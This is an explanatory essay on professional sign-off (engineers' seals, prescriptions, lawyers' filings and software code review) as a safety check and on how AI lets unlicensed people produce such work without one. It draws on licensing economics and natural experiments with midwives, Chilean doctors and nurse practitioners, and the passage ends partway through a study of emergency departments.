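# Professional sign-off as a safety check, and what happens when people use AI to work without it

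## What a professional sign-off is and where the law requires one

A professional sign-off is a named person's formal approval of a piece of work, given before anyone may use it. That person can later be held to account for the approval. Examples include an engineer's stamp on a building plan, a doctor's prescription and a lawyer's signature on a court filing. In these fields, the law lets only people with a credential, meaning a licence or other recognised qualification, give this approval. Software companies also have a colleague approve changes to a program, but they do so by custom or company rule, and the colleague needs no licence.

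Until recently, few people outside a profession could produce its work. AI systems now let a lay producer (someone without the credential that the field normally expects) turn a plain description into building plans, a dosing schedule, a legal brief or a working program without hiring anybody. Professionals use the same tools. In a letter of January 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors told its licence holders of a noticeable national increase in plans and technical analyses generated with AI.

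### Four functions in one signature

A professional sign-off combines four safeguards. The credential limits who may sign, usually through a degree, examinations and years of supervised practice. The approval adds a second look at the work. The signature names a person whom a licensing board can discipline and an injured party can sue. It also creates a gate, a point at which a permit office or a pharmacist can refuse work that lacks a signature.

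The second look is the least certain of these. A lawyer who writes and signs a brief is approving their own work, and so is a doctor who diagnoses and prescribes. The signer provides a second look only when someone or something else made the draft, such as a junior colleague, a drafting office or, increasingly, an AI system. AI therefore turns many professionals from authors into reviewers.

### Engineering: the seal and the building permit

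Each US state licenses engineers under its own statute. The state boards maintain a shared template, the *Model Law* (2023), through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). Under the template, nobody may practise engineering, or offer to, without a licence or an exemption. "Practice" covers any service or creative work that needs engineering training and could affect public health, safety or welfare, including work on machines, products and industrial processes as well as buildings.

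A licensed engineer approves a document by sealing it with a stamp or digital mark that identifies the engineer. Engineers may seal only documents they prepared themselves or that others prepared under their responsible charge, which the template defines as "direct control and personal supervision". A board can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who seals anything else. Unlicensed people who practise engineering, or who use another person's seal, face fines and prosecution. The first offence is a misdemeanour and later ones are felonies.

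The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licence holders, interprets responsible charge strictly. According to NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, an engineer who reviews drawings after somebody else has finished them, with no part in the design, has not met the standard. On that interpretation, an engineer asked to stamp a homeowner's finished AI-made plan would have to take over the design. Utah's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, is more permissive. It lets an engineer seal plans by a person who is exempt from licensing, provided that the engineer reviews them thoroughly and makes any necessary corrections before they go to a building official or client.

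Several boards have explained how responsible charge applies when an engineer uses AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. Licensees are responsible for the results they seal and should not use AI to take on projects outside their existing competence. North Carolina's licensing board goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), under which the engineer must oversee every data input and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Taken literally, that limits AI to saving time on designs the engineer could have produced without it. The Idaho letter enclosed a 2025 NCEES position statement that calls for independent checks of AI output, though Idaho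 has not made it law. All of this guidance addresses licence holders, and lay producers have no licence that a board could revoke.

The seal has force in building because officials check credentials before they review plans or issue permits. The California Legislature's *2023 California Code* (2023) requires any city or county that issues building permits as a condition of construction to first obtain a signed statement that the person responsible for the plans holds the right licence. Under the City of Elk Grove's *Buildings Exempt from Licensed Architect or Registered Engineer Requirements*, each sheet of a non-exempt engineer's final plans carries a signature or seal, a licence number and an expiry date, and staff will not accept plans for review if the responsible person lacks the required registration. For land surveys, the NCEES template forbids a recorder of deeds to file a survey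 map without a surveyor's signature and seal.

In California, too, who may design a building depends on its risk. According to the California Architects Board's *Design Limitations*, a structural engineer may design any building, a civil engineer any building except hospitals and public schools, and an architect any building except the structural portion of a hospital. Section 5537 of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code* lets anyone, licensed or not, draw plans for wood-frame houses of up to two storeys and a basement, wood-frame blocks of up to four dwellings, garages that go with either, and most wood-frame farm buildings. The section does not limit this to owners drawing their own homes.

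The exemption applies only if the structure keeps to conventional framing, meaning the standard patterns and tables in the building code. If any portion departs substantially from them, the building official must require a licensed architect or engineer to prepare and stamp that portion. Some cities give officials further power. The City of Roseville's *Preparing Plans*, for example, allows an official who thinks the preparer is unqualified to require a licensed designer even for an exempt house. When a homeowner submits AI-made plans without an engineer, the permit office has to notice if an unusual beam or a large opening takes the plan outside the tables.

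A much larger exemption covers industry. Hamilton (2019), in *After Tragedy, Calls To End License Exemption*, counted 53 US states and territories with some form of licensing exemption, 16 of them for public utilities. Hamilton was the NSPE's manager of government relations and wrote after the Merrimack Valley gas explosions had drawn attention to the utility exemption in Massachusetts. LegalFix's *Subchapter B. Exemptions* lists employees of private companies, certain utilities and telephone companies among those exempt in Texas. The NCEES template has no such clause for industry. It exempts other recognised professions, people on a provisional licence and subordinates whose work a licence holder supervises and verifies. The states added the industry exemptions themselves, and the NSPE has long wanted them to end these exemptions.

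As a result, most American engineers never need a seal. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, put the licensed share at about 40 per cent among civil engineers, the highest of any branch, and 10 per cent among electrical engineers. Those figures date from 2001, but the reason for them still applies. A licence has little use where a company employs the designer and no agency asks for stamped drawings.

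### Medicine and law: the prescription and the court filing

State laws allow only licence holders to diagnose and treat other people. The sign-off most patients encounter is the prescription. US federal law lets a pharmacist dispense certain drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner. The pharmacist also checks for wrong doses and dangerous combinations, independently of the prescriber.

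Prescription rules, however, only restrict access to certain drugs. Adults may treat themselves by following a diet, taking supplements, combining over-the-counter medicines or stopping a prescribed drug, and no official checks who drew up the plan. A treatment schedule that an AI system wrote for its user therefore goes through a check only if it includes a prescription drug that the user does not already have.

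State bans on unauthorised practice prohibit people without a licence from doing legal work for others, and claimants have begun to invoke those bans against AI companies. Separately, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing in a federal civil case. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the signer believes the legal arguments are warranted and the factual claims are supported by evidence or likely to be. A judge who finds a violation can impose sanctions, and the court must strike an unsigned filing unless someone promptly signs it.

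Federal law has let people conduct their own cases since 1789. Under Rule 11, a litigant without a lawyer must sign their filings personally and makes the same certification a lawyer would. The right to appear without a lawyer covers only a person's own case, so an unlicensed friend may not represent them, and a corporation generally has to appear through a lawyer. Outside court, anyone may write their own contract or will, and normally nobody examines it until a dispute arises.

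### Software: approval without a licence

No US state requires a licence for writing software in general. The industry instead uses code review, in which a programmer reads a colleague's change before it joins the main program. Services that host code let a project's owner block any change that lacks an approval, and they record who approved what. But the owner can switch the rule off, the reviewer has no licence to lose, and a person working alone has no reviewer. People often work alone when vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI system and accepting the code with little or no inspection.

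In June 1998 the Texas engineering board voted to make software engineering a licensed specialty. No exam in the subject existed, so the board used a waiver that let applicants with 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, skip the exams in return for closer scrutiny and more references. *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002), by a member of the board's advisory committee, counted 44 licensed software engineers in May 2002 and judged that the scheme had gone smoothly. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002), by two professors who had doubted the idea from the start, found that it "had practically no effect, either positive or negative". In four years, none of their students had asked about a licence. Forty-four licences are too few to show whether licensing makes software safer, but they suggest there was little demand for a credential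 that the work did not require.

In 2006 the Texas board began requiring every applicant to take an exam, so software engineers had to take one in another discipline. NCEES later approved a software exam after ten state boards wrote in support, and first offered it in 2013. By the start of 2018 it had been held five times, with 81 candidates. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the April 2017 sitting had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. Tim Miller, who ran the exams at NCEES, said people have little reason to take a licensing exam when the boards do not regulate the field. NCEES discontinued the software exam after April 2019.

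The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main US society of computer scientists, had opposed licensing from the beginning. It declared the idea premature in 1999 and the next year left a joint committee that it thought had become too close to the Texas effort. A task force chaired by Knight and Leveson set out the case against licensing, including several practical objections. The general exam that every engineering candidate sits covers chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers study. The exams changed about every three years, too slowly for the subject, and a multiple-choice paper could hardly measure skill in building safety-critical systems. The task force also found it unclear who would count as a software engineer. It asked whether the term covers a person who uses a spreadsheet or designs a website, which is harder to answer now that such a person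 can ask an AI system for a complete application.

The task force also argued that a licensed signer might know nothing about software, because an engineering licence in most states does not name a specialty. The field had no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical systems, and a test of minimal competence would not supply one. Courts had also refused to recognise malpractice by programmers because programming was not a licensed profession. Licensing would have changed that, and the task force feared that juries and insurers would end up defining good practice. A supporter of licensing could reply that this last point is partly an argument in favour, because one purpose of a sign-off is to give injured people someone to sue.

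The strongest argument against licensing was that almost everyone who writes dangerous software works for a company or a government, so the industrial exemption would have excused them. The task force noted that individuals very seldom made safety-critical software and sold it directly to the public. That was true in 2002, and it was a good reason to rely on product standards, regulators and independent inspection instead. It is a weaker reason now that one person with an AI system can build and publish a program that handles other people's money or medical data, with no company behind it. A licence still might not help, since the ACM's doubts about exams and specialties would remain.

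### Three ways past the check

Some AI-made work escapes sign-off because it falls under an exemption that predates AI. In practice, only people who could do the work used to rely on these exemptions. A homeowner who could not follow the framing tables hired someone who could, and a person who could not program did not release programs. AI loosens that limit without any change in the statute, and the work loses both the screening for competence and a professional's second look. A named person is usually still answerable for the work, such as the homeowner who applies for the permit or the litigant who signs the brief, although neither has a licence at stake. Outside checks also remain where they already existed. Permit staff still examine the house plans, and a judge and an opposing lawyer still read the filing. Private software generally has neither a named person nor an outside check.

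In other cases nobody checks for a sign-off before the work is used, or the maker never goes through the check. Someone may build an extension without applying for a permit, or change the dose of a medicine they already have at home. A company may run AI-written control code in its own plant, where no outside official will look at it. Some of this is legal and some is not, but either way nothing prompts the maker to find a qualified person, so the screening and the second look are usually lost. There is a named person only in the weak sense that a court or a board might identify somebody after the harm.

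The remaining way around the check is to use a sign-off that is forged, bought or given without reading the work. The Oklahoma Attorney General's opinion *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026) concerns a permit application that carried a former employee's seal without his approval. A forgery defeats all four functions of a sign-off. No qualified person has checked the work, the name belongs to someone who did not give it, and work that should have been stopped is allowed to proceed.

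It is a different failure when an engineer sells the use of a genuine seal or applies it without reading the drawings. Florida's engineering board, FBPE, warns its licence holders against stamping drawings "without meaningful oversight", a risk it links to remote work and outsourced drafting. AI gives a busy engineer another source of finished-looking drawings to approve. In these cases the engineer is licensed, a board can discipline them, and the permit office's check for a seal works as designed, but the engineer hasn't reviewed the drawings. Permit staff would struggle to notice this because the name, licence number and expiry date would all be in order.

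## The theory of why sign-off should help, and when it should not

The economic case for requiring a sign-off starts with buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated the problem with used cars. The owner knows whether a car runs well but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners drop out.

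In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold even though buyers value each one more than its owner does. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. Every other price is also more than buyers think the average car on offer is worth.

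Akerlof listed licensing among the institutions that counter this problem, along with guarantees, brand names and restaurant chains. *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, a 1979 paper by the economist Hayne Leland, examines when a minimum standard would help. In Leland's model, as the blog Healthcare Economist summarises it, the best sellers have the best alternative uses for their time, so they leave when the price reflects only average quality. Excluding the worst sellers raises the average, buyers pay more, and some better sellers return. But it also removes cheap suppliers. A minimum standard is most likely to help where buyers care a lot about quality, demand hardly falls as prices rise, and quality is cheap to supply.

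Leland concluded that standards improve some markets, and that a profession left to set its own standard will probably set it too high. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality generally produces a market for lemons, but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable in such a market. Hidden quality alone therefore does not justify a licence.

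This theory has never fitted engineering well. Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, point out that firms hire most engineers and can usually judge their work better than patients can judge a doctor's. They quote a trade magazine that described the typical employer as "more or less of an engineer himself". A homeowner who asks an AI system to design a retaining wall lacks that knowledge.

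Neither that homeowner nor the AI company knows whether this particular wall will stand, so the seller is not better informed than the buyer. In Akerlof's model, the market survives when both sides are equally ignorant. The lemons argument therefore gives little reason to require a sign-off on work that people make for themselves. It applies better when the work passes to someone else, such as a later buyer of the house.

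### Harm that its maker cannot pay for

Lawsuits should make people careful about harming others, but only if they have something to lose. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $30,000 or $100,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled an injurer who chooses how much to spend on care, x, which determines the chance p(x) of an accident causing harm h. Society does best when x + p(x) × h is as small as possible. An injurer who must pay for any harm, but whose assets y are less than h, minimises x + p(x) × y instead.

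Suppose a $1,000 check cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The check prevents $2,000 in expected harm, so it is worth doing. But a person with $30,000 can pay no more than that in damages, so the check saves them only $600 in expected payments and they skip it.

The legal rule also affects whether people check. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays even if they were careful, a person with $40,000 saves $800 by checking and still skips it. Under a negligence rule, a careful person owes nothing, so checking removes the whole 3 per cent risk of losing $40,000. That is worth $1,200, and the same person pays for the check. Shavell found that, in general, a negligence rule produces proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does.

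Insurance alone does not fix the problem. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium goes toward losses they would never have paid, so many people will not buy it. A government can make insurance compulsory. In Shavell's model, insured people then take proper care if the insurer can see how careful they are and set premiums to match, but no care if it cannot. Shavell's other remedies include making a third party liable and requiring people to follow safety rules as a condition of the activity.

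Shavell does not discuss professional licensing, but a sign-off combines both of those remedies. It requires some care before anyone can be hurt, and it adds a second person who has a licence, a reputation and often insurance to lose. It may also help insurers, since checking whether an engineer sealed a plan is much easier than checking how carefully a homeowner thought about it.

The argument has limits. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* identifies cases in which people who cannot pay spend too much on making accidents rarer, although never too much on making them milder. More basically, Shavell assumes that injurers know how care changes the odds of an accident. A lay producer may not know that a plan needs checking, and the threat of a larger judgment would not change that. The argument also does not cover people who mainly endanger themselves. Someone following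 an AI-written fasting plan already bears the harm in full, so the only reason for a check is that they might misjudge the risk.

### Making someone else stop bad work

When suing the wrongdoer does not work, the law can put pressure on someone whose help the wrongdoer needs. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability placed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions for it. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter serious misconduct, and private incentives to block it must be missing or too weak. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and stop it reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoer has.

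Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers by how closely they know the people they check. A "bouncer" turns people away on simple signs, while a "chaperone" has a long relationship with a client and can influence what the client does. Responsible charge makes an engineer a chaperone. A permit clerk who checks for a valid seal acts as a bouncer, although Kraakman's theory concerns private parties, not officials.

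AI mostly threatens the third condition. An engineer's refusal to approve a bad plan stops it only if the owner needs the engineer, and an owner who can produce the plan alone needs one only where an official requires an engineer's seal. Zittrain described a similar change in copyright. Large-scale copying once took equipment and a business, so the law could be enforced against that business. Networks then let individuals copy on that scale by doing many small favours for one another, and later file-sharing software removed the need for central websites, which courts could shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to target the software's developers next.

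The equivalent today would be the companies that supply AI systems. They can see a request for a beam calculation but not the house, and a user refused by one system can try another. Liability rules could also punish the companies that check. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor and found it not liable for a customer's allegedly defamatory newsletter. In 1995 a New York court held its competitor Prodigy to a publisher's stricter standard because Prodigy did screen messages. The rulings gave online services a reason to stop screening, and Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year. An engineer asked to glance at a neighbour's AI-made plan has a similar reason to refuse if a glance brings full responsibility.

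American law has since been lenient with intermediaries. According to *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025), technology platforms almost entirely escape liability for what bad actors do on them, because courts and legislatures feared discouraging innovation and assumed that platforms already had enough reason to police themselves. But Kraakman wrote his framework with deliberate wrongdoers in mind. Most lay producers want their plans to be sound, and skip a check because it is expensive or does not occur to them. A cheap, available reviewer might help them more than a strict one.

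### The case that licensing serves the licensed

Many economists think protecting the public is mostly a pretext for licensing. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* that licensing "almost inevitably becomes a tool" for producers to gain a monopoly, as quoted in the Institute for Justice's *Thinkers of Freedom and IJ*. The institute, which campaigns against licensing laws, adds that funeral directors held five of the seven seats on Oklahoma's funeral board and six of seven in Tennessee. The Fraser Institute's *Policy Analysis* (2022) updates Friedman's chapter with the example of New York, which requires barbers to train for 53 days.

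Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued more generally that industries and occupations compete to use the state's power to prohibit, compel, take and give. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, quote his central claim that an industry acquires regulation "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A critique published by ProMarket calls Stigler's evidence crude, including his short study of state licensing laws. The theory has better support in who asks for licensing laws. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, a chapter that uses Illinois figures from 1958, notes that complaints about unlicensed practice did not come from consumers.

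Law and Kim show that the two theories are hard to tell apart because both predict that licensing reduces the number of practitioners and raises their pay. The theories differ on quality, which should rise if the law solves an information problem and stay flat or fall if it only limits competition. They read the American evidence from 1880 to 1930 as favouring the information theory, though they do not rule out the other. Their paper opens with a trade delegation that asked a governor for a licensing law in the name of public safety, and whose spokesman admitted when questioned that it also wanted a monopoly.

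Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gave recent examples in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Tennessee's alarm installers' board pursued a person who had put up a neighbour's doorbell camera. It also told the founder of a face-recognition company that the product required an installer's licence, and the founder lost the business in the months it would have taken to get one. Allensworth sees the same mixture of motives in law, where a contract written by a chatbot may be bad advice, but a good one costs lawyers money.

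In the Mises Institute's *Power and Market*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard observed that unlicensed medical advice is rarely an offence unless someone sells it, although free advice can injure people just as badly. He took this as evidence of the motive behind licensing. Another explanation is that friends who give advice have no fee to gain by exaggerating their skill, and nobody could police their conversations. That explanation is weaker for an AI system that gives the same free advice to millions of people.

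The strongest practical objection to requiring sign-off is that some people never reach a professional. An encyclopedia entry, *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, concludes that licensing has an ambiguous effect on the quality people actually consume, even if it improves the services on sale. In a hypothetical case, 100 households hire electricians and 10 get bad work. After a licensing law raises prices, 70 households hire licensed electricians and 3 get bad work, while 30 do the wiring themselves and 10 of them get it wrong. Hired work has improved, but the number of homes with bad wiring has risen from 10 to 13. AI makes doing the job yourself more attractive, but it may also improve the result.

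Certification is a compromise that tells buyers who is qualified but leaves them free to choose someone else. Leland accepted that it would probably do better than licensing. However, it cannot protect people who had no say in the choice, such as a tenant or a passer-by. Harrison Frye, in *What Could Justify Occupational Licensing Requirements?*, rejects most defences of licensing but finds one promising: some work may need a minimum standard of quality because the social effects without one would be unacceptable. On that view, compulsory sign-off is easier to defend for a block of flats than for an adult's own diet.

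### Counting the defects that get out

These arguments settle when a check could help, but its effect in practice depends on how much work there is and how well people review it. A simple formula keeps track:

Released defects = N × d × (1 − c × r)

N is the number of artifacts, d the share that are defective, c the share that someone reviews, and r the share of defects in reviewed work that the reviewer catches. The formula assumes that each artifact has at most one defect and that someone fixes every defect a reviewer finds. Credentials should lower d by keeping out people who cannot do the work. A gate raises c, and a reviewer with a licence at stake has a reason to keep r high.

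In a hypothetical example, an office produces 1,000 plans, 10 per cent of them defective, and reviews them all. Reviewers catch 80 of the 100 defective plans and miss the other 20. AI then raises output to 5,000 plans and halves the defect rate, but the reviewers work the same hours. They can review 1,000 plans as carefully as before, or review all 5,000 and spend a fifth of the time on each.

| Situation | N | d | c | r | Released defects |
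|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, all reviewed | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 0.8 | 20 |
| With AI, one in five reviewed carefully | 5,000 | 5% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 210 |
| With AI, all reviewed quickly, accuracy unchanged | 5,000 | 5% | 1 | 0.8 | 50 |
| With AI, all reviewed quickly, accuracy halved | 5,000 | 5% | 1 | 0.4 | 150 |
| With AI, all reviewed quickly, accuracy down to a fifth | 5,000 | 5% | 1 | 0.16 | 210 |

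With careful review of one plan in five, 200 of the 210 released defects are in plans that nobody reviewed. Quick review of every plan does better as long as r stays above 0.16. It probably will if most errors are visible at a glance, such as a missing dimension. If finding an error means redoing the calculation, a reviewer with a fifth of the time may find almost nothing. Even if reviewers stayed as accurate as before, 50 defects would be released. Getting back to 20 would take an r of 0.92, which is higher than reviewers achieved with five times as long.

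AI could also bring the total down by making fewer mistakes. With one plan in five reviewed, 5,000 × d × 0.84 equals 20 when the defect rate, d, is about 0.48 per cent, or about one twenty-first of the original 10 per cent. The rate has to fall by a factor of 5 to offset the extra plans and by a further factor of 4.2 to offset the larger share of defects that slip past review.

Holding the total at 20 is a strict test, however, because five times as many people now have a plan. The rate of released defects per plan rises from 2 per cent to 4.2 per cent, and a d of about 2.4 per cent would bring it back to 2. Reviewers could also choose which plans to review. If the 1,000 they picked held 150 of the 250 defects, 130 defects would be released instead of 210. But when review is voluntary, producers choose, and those who ask for it may be cautious people whose plans are fairly sound.

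### Severity, and people who had nobody

The formula counts a misspelt label and an undersized beam as one defect each. Suppose 90 of the office's original 100 defects cost $100 each and the other ten cost $10,000 each. Two reviewers each miss 20 defects, so both have an r of 0.8. The first misses ten of each kind, which cost $101,000 in total. The second misses only $100 defects, which cost $2,000 in total.

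It also leaves out the value of the work. Suppose a sound plan is worth $1,000 to its owner and a defective one costs the owner $10,000, both compared with having no plan. An unreviewed AI plan with a 5 per cent defect rate is then worth $450 on average, and a professionally reviewed plan with a 2 per cent rate is worth $780 before the fee. Someone quoted an $800 fee would have gone without a plan, so the AI plan leaves them better off. Hiring the professional is still the better choice when the fee is below $330.

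The result reverses if other people bear most of the harm. If a defective plan costs $30,000 and only $1,000 of that falls on the owner, the owner gains $900 on average, but the owner and everyone else together lose $550. This is Shavell's problem again, and the benefit to people who could not afford a professional is not enough to show that going without sign-off is worthwhile overall.

Applying the theory to real work requires measuring each quantity. Records of what people build, file and submit can show N, and sometimes c where a gate keeps a log. To estimate d, experts need to examine a sample of AI-made work, including work that never caused trouble, because counts of known failures miss the defects nobody noticed. To estimate r, researchers can give reviewers work that contains known errors and vary how much time they have. Accident investigations show how severe a missed defect can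 be, but not how common missed defects are. The hardest quantity to observe is what lay producers would have done without AI, since a person who never hired an engineer or a lawyer usually leaves no record of having needed one.

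## Natural experiments: what happened when licensing rules changed

Economists can rarely assign licensing rules at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which a rule changed in some places and not in others. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a place that adopted a rule with the change elsewhere over the same years. Suppose deaths in childbirth fall from 700 to 600 per 100,000 births in a state that starts licensing midwives, and from 700 to 650 in a state that does not. The second state's decline suggests that deaths in the first would have fallen by 50 without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining drop of 50.

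That estimate is right only if deaths in the two states would have followed the same trend without the law. A state that licenses midwives may also be cleaning up its water supply. Researchers therefore check whether deaths were already falling faster in that state before the law began, and whether deaths that the law could not have affected also fell faster there afterward.

Rare harms are hard to measure with this method. *Effects of extending residencies on the supply and quality of family medicine* (2023), which examines a Canadian reform that made family doctors train for longer, measures quality partly by how often doctors lost their licences. In Ontario this happened so rarely that the data gave no estimate for several years. The method can also miss people who leave the licensed market, such as households that do their own wiring when electricians' prices rise.

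### American midwives, 1900 to 1940

The best evidence that a licence saved lives comes from American childbirth. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states introduced licences for midwives. Most women then gave birth at home, and one doctor or midwife had sole responsibility for the birth. This makes it easier to link the attendant's skill to the outcome than in a modern hospital, where many specialists treat the same patient. Midwives had been unregulated before these laws, so the study measures the effect of introducing a licence where none existed.

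The authors copied annual death counts from Census Bureau volumes for 1,296 combinations of state and year. On average, 648 mothers died per 100,000 live births. They related the logarithm of this death rate to whether the state required a licence. Their model includes a constant for each state, to account for lasting differences between states, and one for each year, to account for national changes such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. Fuller versions add the number of doctors, the rules for licensing doctors, typhoid deaths as a proxy for dirty water, and a separate trend for each state.

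Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. The earlier working paper, *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare* (2016), estimated a reduction of 6 to 7 per cent. The standard error in the version with state trends implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 3 to 12 per cent. Midwives attended about 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If their share stayed the same and the whole improvement came from their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 per cent.

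Several checks support the result. Maternal deaths did not begin to fall faster in the licensing states before the laws took effect. Better general hygiene should also have reduced deaths from malaria, influenza, tetanus and blood infections unconnected to childbirth, but the laws had no clear relationship with those deaths. Tuberculosis deaths appeared to rise slightly, but that link faded in models that allowed for state trends. Doctors and midwives sometimes hid a maternal death by recording another cause, such as kidney disease, but licensing did not increase deaths recorded under those causes. The size of the effect is less certain. In data from 539 cities and towns, licensing cut maternal deaths by 19 to 22 per cent in the simpler models, but by only 6.7 per cent when each town had its own trend, and that estimate was only marginally significant.

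In eight of the 18 states with figures from before and after the law, a midwife could get a licence with only basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. South Carolina's lessons mostly covered what not to do and simple rules of cleanliness. Even these light requirements cut maternal deaths by about 5 per cent. Adding an exam made no further difference. Requiring graduation from a recognised school seemed to help more, but the difference may be due to chance.

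Under the laws, deaths from childbed fever, an infection that attendants often carried on their hands and clothing, fell by about 8 per cent. Deaths from other complications fell by about 7 per cent, which Anderson and colleagues take as a sign that licensed midwives recognised trouble and called a doctor in time. New Jersey and Washington legally required midwives to call a doctor if labour became abnormal, and several other states banned them from using forceps. Under these rules, a more highly trained person saw the difficult births, but midwives could attend ordinary ones without anyone's approval.

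Enforcement seems to have mattered too. Maternal deaths fell by about 9 per cent in towns and cities, where officials applied the laws more strictly, and by 3.5 per cent in rural areas, though the rural figure is statistically uncertain. The number of midwives recorded in the census did not fall. It averaged 74 per 100,000 women of childbearing age, and licensing was associated with an increase of about 12, which could be chance. But the census mostly missed the untrained relatives and neighbours who attended births, so we cannot tell from it how many women lost their usual helper.

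Doctors had led the campaign against midwives, but studies from the time found that women attended by doctors died more often than women attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too freely and carried infection from other patients.

Law and Kim found a similar pattern when states tightened the rules for doctors in the same period. States with stricter rules had fewer infant deaths and fewer deaths from appendicitis and childbirth, where a good doctor could make a difference. They had no fewer deaths from cancer or diabetes, or overall. The childbirth result is weaker than the midwife study because it uses data from only two years, 1920 and 1930. Law and Kim also found that licensing increased the number of malpractice cases in state appeal courts. They suggest that it defined the local standard of care, which made it easier for patients to win. This is rare evidence that a credential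 can make professionals easier to hold to account, whether or not it improves their work.

### More doctors or better doctors in Chile

Licensing that keeps out weak doctors also reduces the number of doctors. In *Physicians' Occupational Licensing and the Quantity-Quality Trade-Off* (2025), Atal, Larroucau and colleagues measured both effects in Chile, where the licensing exam has 180 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 51 out of 100. Between 2009 and 2018 the number of candidates grew fivefold, mainly because more foreign-trained doctors took the exam, and the pass rate fell from 92 to 58 per cent.

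By 2018 public hospitals had about 50 per cent more full-time doctors than in 2011, but their average exam score had dropped by 3 points since 2013. The hospital death rate barely changed, as one would expect if the two trends cancelled out.

A struggling hospital might hire more doctors, so comparing hospitals directly could make extra doctors look harmful. The study instead used the places where earlier doctors from the same region of origin already worked to predict where new doctors would go. A 1 per cent cut in the number of doctors raised the in-hospital death rate by 0.55 per cent. A fall of one standard deviation in the doctors' average quality, as inferred from exam scores, raised it by 21 per cent. A hospital that lost 10 per cent of its doctors would therefore need the average quality of the rest to be 0.26 standard deviations higher to keep its death rate level. Admissions rose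 almost in proportion to the number of doctors but did not depend on the doctors' exam scores.

These estimates suggest that the exam measures something that matters to patients. Raising the pass mark would have only a small effect, though, because it would exclude only the doctors who score just above the old one. Atal and colleagues calculate that raising it by 10 per cent in 2018 would have cut the death rate by about 0.1 per cent and admissions by about 0.5 per cent. The change would break even if society valued each lost admission at about $12,000, or 1.6 times the yearly minimum wage. The effect would also shrink over time, because candidates can retake the exam. Of those who failed at their first attempt in 2013, 83 per cent had passed by 2018.

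The hospital death rate leaves out people whom no hospital admitted, and about 40,000 Chileans a year die while on a waiting list. Waiting did not cause all of those deaths, but they are a reason to judge licensing by what happens to people still waiting for care, as well as to the patients of licensed doctors. In US states that began to accept doctors' licences from other states, the share of people with a personal doctor or other healthcare provider rose by 6 percentage points, according to *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*

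A demanding licence may also deter more able practitioners. In *Doctors Without Borders?*, Sauer and Kugler studied immigrant doctors who had to requalify to get a licence, and found signs that the less able were more likely to do so. This fits Leland's assumption that the best sellers have the best alternatives, but Sauer and Kugler inferred this pattern from the returns to having a licence, not from patients' health.

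### Nurses working without a doctor's supervision

Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients. American states differ in how much they let these nurses do without a doctor. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2014) found that a routine check-up for a child cost 3 to 16 per cent more where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs. It found no evidence that the rules affected infant mortality or malpractice premiums. But infant deaths are rare and few of them depend on who signs a prescription, so the study could easily have missed a modest change in quality. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* found that parents rated their children's health more highly after states let these nurses practise independently.

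The evidence from emergency departments is less favourable. In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, began letting nurse practitioners work without supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022, revised 2025) uses 1.1 million emergency visits to compare patients who arrived at the same department at the same time of year, week and day, but when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty. The number on duty has little to do with how ill a patient is, so the comparison works almost like random assignment.

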